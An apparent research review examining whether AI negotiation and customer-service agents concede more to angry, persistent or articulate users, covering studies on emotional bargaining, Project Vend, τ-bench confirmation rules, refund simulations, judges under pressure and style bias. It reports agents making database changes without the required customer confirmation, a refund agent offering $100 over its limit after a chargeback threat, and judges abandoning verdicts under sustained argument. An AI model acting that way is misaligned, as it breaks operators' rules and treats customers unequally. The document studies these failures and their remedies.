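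The effect of a buyer's emotions depended on the seller's model. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust but resisted sadness and fear, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to negative emotions. But buyers with positive emotions closed more deals, and Long and colleagues conclude that negative emotions make negotiations more likely to break down.

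In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, by an average of 12.7 per cent of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5 per cent for happy ones. The experiment used five older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Buyer and seller ran on the same model and bargained over 350 products, each side with one of five emotions or none. The products ranged from a $6 grocery item to a $12.5 million property, so the most expensive items may dominate these averages.

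Angry buyers seldom took the lower prices. They reached a deal in 0.39 per cent of their talks, compared with 28.91 per cent for happy buyers. The last column of the table below estimates what a buyer gained per attempt. It is the share of talks that ended in a deal multiplied by the average discount in those deals.

| Buyer's emotion | Talks ending in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Discount per talk |
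|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, and fearful buyers did best among completed deals. But happy buyers did best per attempt because they closed so many more deals.

The design of the study partly explains these low deal rates. Luca and colleagues set the buyer's budget below the seller's cost in half of the talks, so even perfect bargainers could have agreed on a price only in the other half. The buyer's model also made the final decision to accept or reject. Buyers told to be angry rejected the offer in 87 per cent of their talks, but this shows how the model responds to that instruction, not how much anger sellers will tolerate.

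The instruction for anger also told agents to "resist aggressive discount requests", which makes sense for a seller but not for a buyer. Luca and colleagues ran a second version that named only the emotion, and angry buyers still closed almost no deals, so the wording is not the main cause.

Aggressive bargaining got buyers lower prices in a game where talks seldom failed. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025), six older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, bargained over an item that cost the seller 40 units and was worth up to 60 to the buyer. Buyers prompted to be competitive paid 46.4 on average, against 51.0 for buyers with no assigned character. They failed to reach a deal in 4 per cent of rounds, compared with 8 per cent for the others. Buyers told to be cunning or to plead desperation paid about 47.

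Long and colleagues also looked for a way to win concessions without losing deals. They generated many patterns for switching between emotions mid-negotiation and scored each by how much the buyer saved and how quickly, with failed negotiations scoring zero. They repeatedly recombined the best patterns. Buyers using the results saved more than those with a fixed emotion and closed nearly every deal. The researchers developed and tested the patterns on the same sellers, so it isn't clear that they would work on an unfamiliar agent.

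A customer usually loses less when talks fail in a refund dispute than in a sale. If Morgan angrily rejects a $10 credit, the shop has little reason to withdraw it, and Morgan can still accept it a minute later. So for refunds, the evidence that some sellers concede to anger matters more than the evidence that angry buyers walk away. But the evidence about sellers comes from price haggling, and the models in *EvoEmo* differed so much that an angry customer might gain at one shop and get nothing extra at another.

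### Do simulated customers predict real ones?

A model told to be angry or agreeable may do so in every message, while an agreeable person still has moods and interests. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people. They ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, with the simulated user high or low in agreeableness and extraversion, and then had 290 people take the user's role in the same five scenarios. Two were negotiations with an AI hiring manager over salary and start date, and in the other three the AI had a reason to mislead the user.

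In the simulated hiring talks, the candidate's personality had the largest effects, and agreeable candidates won fewer points. With real people, agreeableness had only minor effects, and the AI's design mattered more, especially whether it showed the candidate its reasoning. Showing the reasoning lowered the points scored when the two sides' interests were directly opposed and raised them when both sides could gain.

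This evidence against simulation is weaker than it first appears. Of the 116 people in the hiring talks, 107 scored high on agreeableness, so the results for disagreeable people come from only nine participants. Cohen and colleagues' method also doesn't test for statistical significance. Extraversion was more evenly split, with 42 people high and 74 low, and extraverts still scored somewhat more points.

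Other research suggests that simulations exaggerate effects. Cohen and colleagues cite a study that repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people. The gaps between angry, happy and neutral buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* may also be inflated.

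Simulated customers may also give in too easily. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports an experiment where groups of people and groups of language models gained similar totals from bargaining. The models made cautious offers that were usually accepted, while people conceded less and were refused more often. If simulated customers are similarly cautious, tests that use them could understate how much a stubborn person can get.

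Drawing on the MIT competition, Curhan argues in the MIT Sloan announcement that anyone negotiating with an AI agent may "still need to act like a human". But the competition's main results compare agents' instructions and provide little evidence about human customers. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations with the agents. People's ratings of how the talks went correlated with the models' ratings (*r* = 0.54), which supports using models to predict the impression an agent makes but doesn't show that warmer people got better prices.

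In *Customer – Software Agent Negotiations Using Large Language Model*, Vahidov and Carbonneau (2025) had real customers bargain over a phone plan with a sales agent that either used a language model or did not. The agent with the model got better prices for the company. A well-designed agent can therefore bargain effectively with people, unlike the model sellers in the house sale. However, this comparison doesn't show which customers paid less.

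Simulations could still reduce the number of people a test needs. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes a method that combines a small set of human results with many model predictions, and uses the human results to keep the conclusions valid for people. For example, a shop could have a few hundred real customers complain to its agent in different tones, then rely on simulated complaints only as far as they predict what those customers received.

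## Do users who keep pushing get more?

Unlike a buyer negotiating a price, a customer who wants a larger refund usually has nothing to trade and can only ask again. Anthropic has tested how an agent responds to these repeated requests, using real people as the customers.

### Staff against a shopkeeping agent

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

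According to Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report, from June 2025, employees talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes. Many other people then used those discounts to get their own quoted prices lowered. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

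Anthropic didn't count how often each person asked, so the trial can't show how much more the persistent employees got. Some of the generosity needed no pushing, because Claudius often quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Fortune (2026) reports that about 25 of its editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, a later purchasing agent from Andon Labs, and that it refused to get them edible insects, firearms or marijuana. An agent can refuse forbidden goods and still give way on price, where its instructions leave it a choice.

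Anthropic changed several things at once for the next phase. The shop moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with revised instructions. Claudius got a system for keeping customer records and could always see what each item in stock had cost. It had to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius.

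Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that after the AI manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full price of a sale. The manager approved roughly eight in every nine of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and turned down more than a hundred. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

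Anthropic gives more credit to the required checks and to better prompts. It also says employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people were asking. When Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were new to it, they found ways to get things free. Futurism reports that the newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

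A newer model showed the opposite fault. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which Claude Opus 5 ran a vending business for profit and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Customers would probably gain little by pushing such an agent, and even those with valid claims might get nothing.

### Skipping a required step

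Claudius had few fixed rules, so it is hard to say which of its concessions were mistakes. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a rule that is easy to check. Under the airline policy in *τ-bench*, the agent must describe any booking, change, cancellation or refund and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before going ahead. The benchmark's simulated customers normally say yes at once.

Sikaroudi added an instruction that made every customer impatient. When the agent first asked them to confirm a change, they pushed back with a line such as "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." They said yes only if the agent asked again, so it could still complete every task by asking twice.

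The benchmark's standard agent often went ahead without the yes. Sikaroudi compared it with an agent built on Concordat, a software library that controls which tools the model can use at each stage.

| Model | Agent | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change | Task-runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
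| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

When the customers were cooperative, the standard agent running on Haiku made no unconfirmed changes in any of the 50 tasks, so the impatience caused the lapses, at least for that model. Sikaroudi also read the customer message that came before each of 49 of the unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or said something unrelated, such as giving a user ID, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

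Concordat treats a conversation as a set of states. For each state, the developer defines which actions are allowed and which state each action leads to. On every turn, the software shows the model only the tools allowed in the current state. The airline version has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The agent can look things up in either, but it can use the tools that change the database only in "confirmed". A customer's message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the conversation to "confirmed", and any other message moves it back. If the model calls a hidden tool anyway, the software returns an error instead of running it. This was seldom necessary, and in the first Haiku run under pressure, the model tried to make a change too early only once.

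The zeros in the table follow from the design, because Sikaroudi used the same test of whether the user had said yes both to control the tools and to count violations. The test is crude and would accept "yes, but not that one" as consent. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use. The informative results are how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little the restriction hurt performance.

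With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer task-runs than the standard agent, a gap small enough to be chance. In 11 of the 13 task-runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the impatient customer to a person, while the standard agent broke the rule. The restriction therefore stopped impatient customers from forcing a change, but they could still get through to human staff. Before the gpt-4.1 test, Sikaroudi told the Concordat agent not to treat pushback as a confirmation or a reason for a transfer, but to restate the change and ask again. In that test, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. The change of model may explain part of the improvement.

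*τ-bench*'s own score can miss violations because it passes a task if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has given the customer the required information. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still passed 8 of them because the final bookings were correct. An operator that checks only final outcomes would miss the same violations.

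These results show that pressure can make an agent break procedure, which is different from winning a larger benefit. Most of the impatient customers got what they would have got by saying yes, a little sooner. One customer, who asked gpt-4.1 to downgrade a family's flights and then told it to stop asking, did worse because the standard agent made a new booking that nobody had requested. In the same case, the Concordat agent asked again, received a yes and made the one correct change.

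Sikaroudi's paper also includes a design for refunds. The agent must verify the customer's identity before it can propose an amount, and only a person can approve the payment. Morgan could not argue such an agent into paying early. The model still chooses the amount to propose, and Morgan's follow-ups could raise it.

### Pushing for a larger credit

The ServiceBench complaint simulations by Ng and colleagues come closer to Morgan's case because the agent could decide how much goodwill to offer, up to $200 per case. Its instructions were to start with the lowest reasonable amount and be conservative about offering more. Agents usually made an offer early, so customers who pushed were often trying to improve on it.

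In one conversation, a customer had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership and then found that it didn't cover the trip. The agent, Qwen3-32B, first offered a $50 credit. It raised the offer to $200 when the customer said that $50 wasn't close to the price, and kept it there after the next objection. When the customer mentioned disputing the charge with the bank, the agent offered $300, which was $100 over its limit. The customer then asked for the full $399, and the agent cut its offer back to $200. The customer left, promising to complain to the transport regulator. The final offer was four times the first, but $100 less than the customer could have had by accepting the previous one.

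Holding firm is also a problem when an agent's first answer is wrong, as may have happened in another case with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A 71-year-old wheelchair user had booked an accessible ride, but the driver refused to help load the chair and complained throughout the journey. After hearing the details, the agent offered a $50 credit. Over the next three messages, the customer asked for the fare back and threatened to go to regulators, and the agent repeated the same offer each time. Its instructions allowed a refund when the company had not delivered the service as promised, so the customer was arguably entitled to one.

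Ng and colleagues simulated customers with four manners, combining assertive or passive with warm or cold. They report that agents conceded too much to highly aggressive customers and were too reactive with passive ones, failing to take the lead. They instructed the passive, cold customers to give few details unless the agent asked specific questions. Lee behaves much like these customers, while Morgan persists long enough for more facts to come out.

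Two different models also played the customer with the same agents. As the agent, GPT-5 offered an average of $36.00 to customers played by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $52.90 to customers played by another copy of GPT-5. Its average stayed between $49.40 and $54.70 in five runs with GPT-5 customers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT-5 customers also kept the conversation going longer. But the other six agents' averages changed by about $4 or less, even though most of their conversations also grew longer. Sending more messages therefore doesn't reliably get a customer more money, and how much the customer's behaviour matters depends on the agent.

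Models handled complaints better with written procedures. Ng and colleagues gave four of the models step-by-step guidance of the kind companies give their staff. GPT-5 then gave each conversation three scores from 1 to 5, for the fairness of the remedy, the process and the personal treatment. The table shows the average of the three scores.

| Model | Score without guidance | Score with procedures | Goodwill without guidance | Goodwill with procedures |
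|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.92 | $53.80 | $52.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.90 | $49.40 | $45.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.40 | $71.47 | $74.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.84 | $10.66 | $19.80 |

GPT-5 handled complaints better at almost the same cost. Llama 3.3 70B nearly doubled its spending, but it had been offering so little that this may have been an improvement too. Even with the same procedures, Qwen3-32B offered almost four times as much as Llama, so the procedures did not make offers consistent across models. When Ng and colleagues added examples of past cases to the procedures, most of the gain in scores disappeared. They suspect that the models had trouble reconciling the examples with the general steps.

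Extra training changed spending more than written guidance did. After training on good examples and on pairs of better and worse replies, Qwen3-8B, a small model, offered an average of $44.59, down from $86.25. Its fairness score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, and more customers accepted the outcome. An agent can therefore offer less money and still satisfy customers, but these averages don't show whether the training narrowed the gap between customers who push and those who don't.

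### Ten rounds of disagreement

Conversations about complaints mix pressure with new information, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, holds the case fixed and varies only the pressure. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made borderline judgments, such as whether a text was toxic or written by an AI. The researchers then challenged each judgment for ten turns.

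Some challenges expressed mild doubt, and others gave a counterargument, cited an expert or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another language model wrote each new challenge in response to the judge's last reply. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. On the five-point scale, the researchers counted a change only if the score moved by at least two points.

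| Challenge | Yes/no verdict, turn 1 | Yes/no verdict, turn 10 | Five-point score, turn 1 | Five-point score, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Arguments adapted by a model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

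Repeating the same mild challenge had almost no further effect after the second turn. The claim of consensus stopped changing more verdicts at about the fourth turn. Adapted arguments kept changing verdicts through all ten turns. If refund agents respond the same way, Morgan's third follow-up would add little if it only repeated the second, but might still work if it answered the agent's latest reason for refusing. Users' own AI agents could write such replies automatically.

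Yes/no verdicts tended to change at the first challenge or not at all, while five-point scores drifted over several turns. The amount of a goodwill credit is more like a score than a yes/no verdict, so it may drift the same way. The lounge customer's credit did rise in steps, but one conversation is weak evidence.

When the right answer was known, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes judges made under scripted challenges moved away from it, as did 70 per cent under adapted arguments. The researchers conclude that pressure usually makes judges worse. But a judge that was right about 60 per cent of the time and changed yes/no verdicts at random would also make about 60 per cent of its changes in the wrong direction. The figures do show that a change of mind under pressure is poor evidence that the first verdict was wrong.

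A model that gives consistent verdicts can still change them under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers repeated a question, added random characters to the prompt or reordered the arguments, but 44 per cent under sustained pressure. An operator that tests its agent by sending each complaint twice would therefore not learn how the agent treats a customer who argues.

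Verdicts also changed more often on items where the nine models had disagreed at the start. For a refund agent, these would probably be cases that depend on a vague phrase such as "a significant impact". The researchers deliberately chose difficult items. In one dataset, verdicts on an ordinary sample changed 5 to 13 percentage points less often under scripted challenges, but almost as often under adapted arguments. The judges had no money to give away and no company policy to follow, so an operator can't tell from these percentages how often its own agent would yield.

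### Where agents hold firm

An explicit rule makes an agent more stable. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models played a purchasing assistant that employees of an imaginary firm consulted before buying toner. A regulation covered purchases over $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

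In one test, the employee neutrally asked the assistant to double-check its recommendation. The assistant kept recommendations that followed the regulation 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and often changed those that broke it to a certified supplier. GLM 4.7 Flash was an exception and tended to abandon correct answers and keep wrong ones. For the other models, questioning an answer mostly led to a better one, the reverse of the pattern in *Jagged Judges*. The most likely reason is that the assistant could check its answer against a written rule and a plain fact about each supplier, whereas the judges could only look again at a borderline item.

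The wording of the rule also mattered. When it said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19 to 100 per cent. Agents could be similarly inconsistent in applying a refund policy that says they "may consider" the customer's circumstances.

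Okamoto and colleagues also had employees apply pressure in their first message. When an employee bluntly claimed the right to decide, GPT-OSS-120B still recommended a certified supplier 67 per cent of the time, but Qwen 3.5 Flash did so only 12 per cent of the time. An urgent deadline was more effective than a blunt demand or an appeal to save money. With the loosely worded rule and a small, unlikely fine, the deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. Some models seldom complied under those conditions even without the deadline, but GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen had been among the most reliable.

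The researchers then told the models to follow all laws whatever the user asked. Qwen returned to full compliance despite the deadline. GPT-OSS-120B reached 45 per cent, and three models remained at zero. A general instruction to resist users therefore protects only some agents.

Unlike in customer service, the employee and the assistant worked for the same firm, and breaking the rule saved that firm money. A customer asking for a refund wants the firm to spend money, so an agent instructed to control costs has a reason to resist that the purchasing assistant lacked.

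### New facts and repeated requests

Mentioning the deadline was more than insistence, because the certified suppliers needed seven or eight days to deliver and the others two or three. A genuine deadline was therefore relevant to the choice of supplier, but the regulation made no exception for it. Whether a new statement should change an agent's answer depends on whether it is true and whether the rule gives it any weight.

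Morgan's follow-ups can be sorted in the same way. If Morgan adds that the lamp was also cracked, the shop has a second failure to deal with. If Morgan sends a photograph showing that the parcel came a day later than the database shows, the shop should correct the date. Pointing out a clause that the agent overlooked adds no fact about the delivery, but it gives the agent a reason to correct a mistake. Saying for the third time that $6 is an insult gives the agent no new facts and no reason to change its decision.

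Ng and colleagues tested agents that had all the facts from the start. These agents scored higher on all three parts of fairness and offered moderately more goodwill than agents that had to draw the story out gradually. Customers who send more messages may therefore get part of their larger credits because they reveal more of what happened. That part is fair to them, but not to customers like Lee, whom the agent never asked for more details.

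A matched-pair test could separate the effect of persistence from the effect of new information. A researcher would send an agent the same complaint in two separate conversations, then send follow-ups of equal length and tone. One follow-up would add a fact that matters under the policy, and the other would only repeat the request. A fair agent would change its answer after the first and keep the same answer after the second, though it might explain it more clearly.

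Asking again can get a customer more even if the agent is immune to pressure. Suppose the agent grants a credit at random in a share *p* of identical cases, and a refused customer can open a new chat that contains no trace of the old one. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 30 per cent, a customer who tries once has a 30 per cent chance of getting the credit, and one who is willing to try up to four times has a 76 per cent chance without being any more persuasive.

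How much a user gains by starting a new chat depends on how much the agent's answers vary. *Jagged Judges* found that irrelevant changes altered between 2 and 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, which would leave little to gain. Cao's airline tests showed larger swings on tasks where the policy had gaps. A shop can remove the advantage by showing its agent the earlier decision and the reason for it, so that a new chat continues the old case. Otherwise, trying again takes only the customer's time, or none of it if the customer's own software files the complaint.

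## Do articulate or well-informed users get more for the same complaint?

Morgan also writes better than Lee, and a customer who writes well may get more from a single message than another customer with the same facts. An agent should respond to a request's content, meaning what the customer says happened, and ignore its delivery, meaning how the customer expresses it, including vocabulary, grammar and politeness. A fair test therefore has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

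### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest built such a test from complaints about financial companies published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of age (young or old), setting (urban, suburban or rural), education (high school or college) and socioeconomic status (low, middle or high). Both models were instructed to keep every fact and change only the style.

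Three systems then decided what each complainant should get: nothing, a non-monetary step such as correcting a record, or money. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-mini each chose one option and judged only the versions it had written. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, judged both sets and returned a probability for each option.

Priest first explored the data on 2,000 complaints. Priest then recorded the main predictions and settled on the analysis before any model had rewritten another 1,000 complaints, and ran the analysis on those once. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from picking out whichever patterns happen to appear.

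Nine of the 12 predictions about which styles would do better were supported. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies, but there was no detectable difference between urban, suburban and rural styles.

The gaps in how often the systems paid were small. Among the 1,000 held-out complaints, the largest gap by age, education or status was GPT-4o mini's education gap of 0.47 percentage points. If 100,000 people sent in complaints like these, the model would pay about 8,900 of them if they all wrote in the college style and about 8,400 if they all wrote in the high-school style. But 0.47 points isn't a firm ceiling, because GPT-4o mini's gap between high and low status was 0.84 points when Priest added the 2,000 earlier complaints.

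Style made more difference to remedies other than money. When GPT-4o mini's decisions were scored 0 for no action, 1 for a non-monetary step and 2 for money, complaints in the college style averaged 0.032 higher than those in the high-school style. The average score equals the share of complaints that get any action plus the share that get money. Subtracting the 0.0047 gap in the share that get money leaves about 0.027, so roughly 2,700 more complaints per 100,000 would get some action in the college style.

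### Two versions, two answers

After the main results were known, Priest also checked how often two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money. To turn Jev's probabilities into decisions, Priest paid the complaints with the highest probability of a monetary remedy, up to the same total as each GPT model had paid. The table scales the results to 100,000 complaints.

| System | Complaints paid | Complaints where two styles get different monetary decisions | Chance that a paid complaint would go unpaid in another style |
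|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8,600 | 3,800 | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11,400 | 6,300 | 28% |
| Jev, paying as many as GPT-4o mini | 8,600 | 3,300 | 19% |
| Jev, paying as many as GPT-5-mini | 11,400 | 2,600 | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If 100,000 complaints were each written in two randomly chosen styles, GPT-4o mini would pay only one of the two versions for 3,800 of them. In half of those cases, 1,900, it would pay the first version. It would pay 8,600 first versions in all, so about 22 per cent of those would have gone unpaid in the second style. With GPT-5-mini, more than a quarter of the people who got money would have got none if they had put the same facts another way.

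As in the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Carol and Dev, these swings mostly cancel out in the group averages. Suppose GPT-4o mini decides 3,800 complaints differently depending on whether they are written in the college or high-school style. If it pays only the college version of 2,135 and only the high-school version of the other 1,665, the college group receives just 470 more payments.

Most of the variation had little to do with the imagined writer's background. Priest measured how far Jev's probabilities moved by adding up the changes in all three and halving the total. A move from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 50, 38 and 12 per cent counts as 0.10. The average move was 0.021 when Jev judged the same text twice, and 0.058 when Priest reversed the order of the options. It was 0.091 between the two models' rewrites in the same style and 0.092 when the style differed too, so changing the style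 added almost nothing to the effect of rewording the complaint.

In a fuller analysis, Priest broke down the variation in Jev's probability of paying a given complaint. Style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6 per cent. Which model did the rewriting accounted for 47 per cent, which could matter to users who have an AI write their complaints. The wording of individual rewrites accounted for 39 per cent, though that figure may include some style effects. The remaining 12 per cent came from option order and random noise.

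Some inconsistency would remain even if every customer used the same words. When Priest had GPT-4o mini judge the same texts again on a later day, it chose a different remedy in 2.8 per cent of cases.

### Style and facts

To find out what the models were responding to, Priest had Jev score each version on 19 attributes, grouped into delivery, structure and content. Structure includes whether events appear in order and whether the request is clear. The rewrites changed delivery a great deal, structure somewhat and content hardly at all.

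Priest then estimated how much GPT-4o mini's education and status gaps shrank after controlling for these scores. Delivery accounted for 0.014 of the 0.032 education gap, structure for 0.010 and content for 0.002. For the 0.026 status gap, the figures were 0.012, 0.010 and 0.003. Delivery thus accounted for about four to seven times as much of the gaps as content did. Structure accounted for nearly as much as delivery, and it is harder to dismiss as irrelevant because a complaint is easier to judge correctly when its events are in order. These are correlations, and the scores came from Jev, one of the systems tested.

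GPT-4o mini favoured some groups' writing styles even though it couldn't tell the groups apart. When it had to label the writers, it labelled 96 per cent of them young and 92 per cent college-educated. An operator therefore couldn't rule out this bias by asking the model to identify the writer's group.

Facts mattered far more than style. Priest had GPT-4o mini edit 200 complaints in two ways. One edit added a specific error by the bank, the amount it cost the writer and a document that proved it. The other made the problem the writer's own mistake or something the writer had agreed to. GPT-4o mini's decisions rose by an average of 1.17 on the three-point scale after the helpful edit and fell by 0.41 after the harmful one. The difference of 1.58 between the two versions is 49 times the largest gap between styles in GPT-4o mini's decisions.

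The same ratio was 75 for Jev and 387 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's ratio is so high because its largest style gap was only about a tenth of GPT-4o mini's. Yet GPT-5-mini changed its monetary decision between two versions of a complaint more often than any other system, although the two GPT models judged different sets of rewrites.

The ratios show that the systems took the content of complaints into account. They don't show that every fact outweighs every style, because Priest tested a documented error by the bank, which nearly settles the case, and not a minor detail such as Lee's spoiled weekend.

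Articulate customers probably benefit most from knowing which facts to include. Two people may have the same bank statement, but only one may realise it's worth mentioning. Agents often make their first offer early, so a customer who leaves out a fact may not get a second chance to supply it. When the agents tested by Ng and colleagues had the whole story from the start, their replies engaged more directly with the complaint and were more empathetic.

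### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If delivery causes the gaps, delivering every complaint the same way should close them. Priest tested this on 500 of the held-out complaints, each in all 36 styles. GPT-4o mini first rewrote every version in plain, polite English with events in order. The decision system then judged only the rewritten text. An operator could add this step without changing its decision model, for roughly the cost of one extra decision per complaint.

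| GPT-4o mini's gap | As written | After rewriting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, three-point scale | 0.031 | 0.002 | 94% |
| Status, three-point scale | 0.024 | 0.003 | 87% |
| Education, payments per 100,000 | 630 | 140 | 78% |
| Status, payments per 100,000 | 800 | 420 | 48% |

The gaps nearly disappeared on the three-point scale, but the status gap in payments only halved. All the remaining gaps could be due to chance. Priest also repeated the comparison with new decisions on 100 complaints, but that sample was too small to confirm the reductions.

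The same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps. Jev had favoured older styles by 0.015 and college styles by 0.008. After the rewriting, it favoured younger styles by 0.012 and high-school styles by 0.007. The rewritten texts still contained some of each group's vocabulary, though Priest doesn't establish why the gaps changed direction. When Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and averaged the results, Jev's gaps almost disappeared.

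Rewriting complaints in a standard style didn't make decisions about individuals more consistent. The standard version is another rewording, so it can tip a borderline case just as the customer's own wording can. With a majority vote across the three standard styles, the share of pairs that got different monetary decisions from GPT-4o mini fell only from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, a drop that could be chance, and the extra versions tripled the cost.

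Rewriting complaints in a standard form left the systems almost as sensitive to facts as before, but it sometimes changed what a customer had said. Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare the original and rewritten texts. In 6.5 per cent of cases, at least one of them flagged a change that could affect the remedy. The rewritten complaints were also less emotional. Distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, which some regulators expect firms to notice, so Priest recommends keeping the original for the case record and for any human reviewer.

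### Dialects and real customers

Models rewrote the complaints in Priest's 36 styles, using stereotypes of, say, an older person of low status. Real people may differ from these stereotypes, including in which facts they mention. Some rewrites also altered facts. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3 per cent of rewrites for changes that could affect the remedy and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7 per cent, but they seldom flagged the same ones. Altered facts don't seem to explain the inconsistency, because GPT-4o mini's decisions on money differed almost as often among versions of a complaint that neither model had flagged as among all versions.

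The two GPT models were small, and stronger models may behave differently. All three systems judged each complaint in a single step. A customer-service agent can ask questions, and the customer can correct a misunderstanding. Priest didn't test dialect, race, gender or English as a second language.

Researchers have studied dialect for longer. In the "matched-guise" experiments, which date from 1960 and inspired Priest's method, listeners judged speakers from recordings in different languages or dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a later study in which one person telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the caller got far fewer appointments when using African American or Chicano English than when using standard American English. A voice agent may be able to detect the same cues.

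In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied the method to language models. They gave models texts with the same meaning in standard American English and African American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. Abdullah and Orji report that most of the models linked African American English with more negative traits than any stereotypes of African Americans researchers had recorded in people since the 1930s. The same models were comparatively favourable to African Americans when a text named the writer's race. Larger models were no less prejudiced, and training on human feedback mainly hid the prejudice.

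Later studies have found similar associations in newer models and other dialects. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models with 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and asked what sort of tenant, neighbour or roommate the writer would be. They measured how much more or less likely the model was to choose each adjective after the dialect sentence than after the standard American one. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives. They preferred Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety, to standard American English for tenants but rated it lower for closer relationships such as roommates. The models therefore seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the group that speaks it. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two Nigerian speakers checked them.

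Models may show more dialect bias when they compare people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness, with each pair expressing the same intent in African American and standard English. The gaps between the two dialects' ratings were larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately, though not consistently in other versions of Llama. If refund agents behave similarly, one that ranks complaints to share out a fixed budget could be more biased than one that decides each case alone. Training Llama-3.1-8B to give both tweets in a pair the same score reduced the gaps for some traits, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

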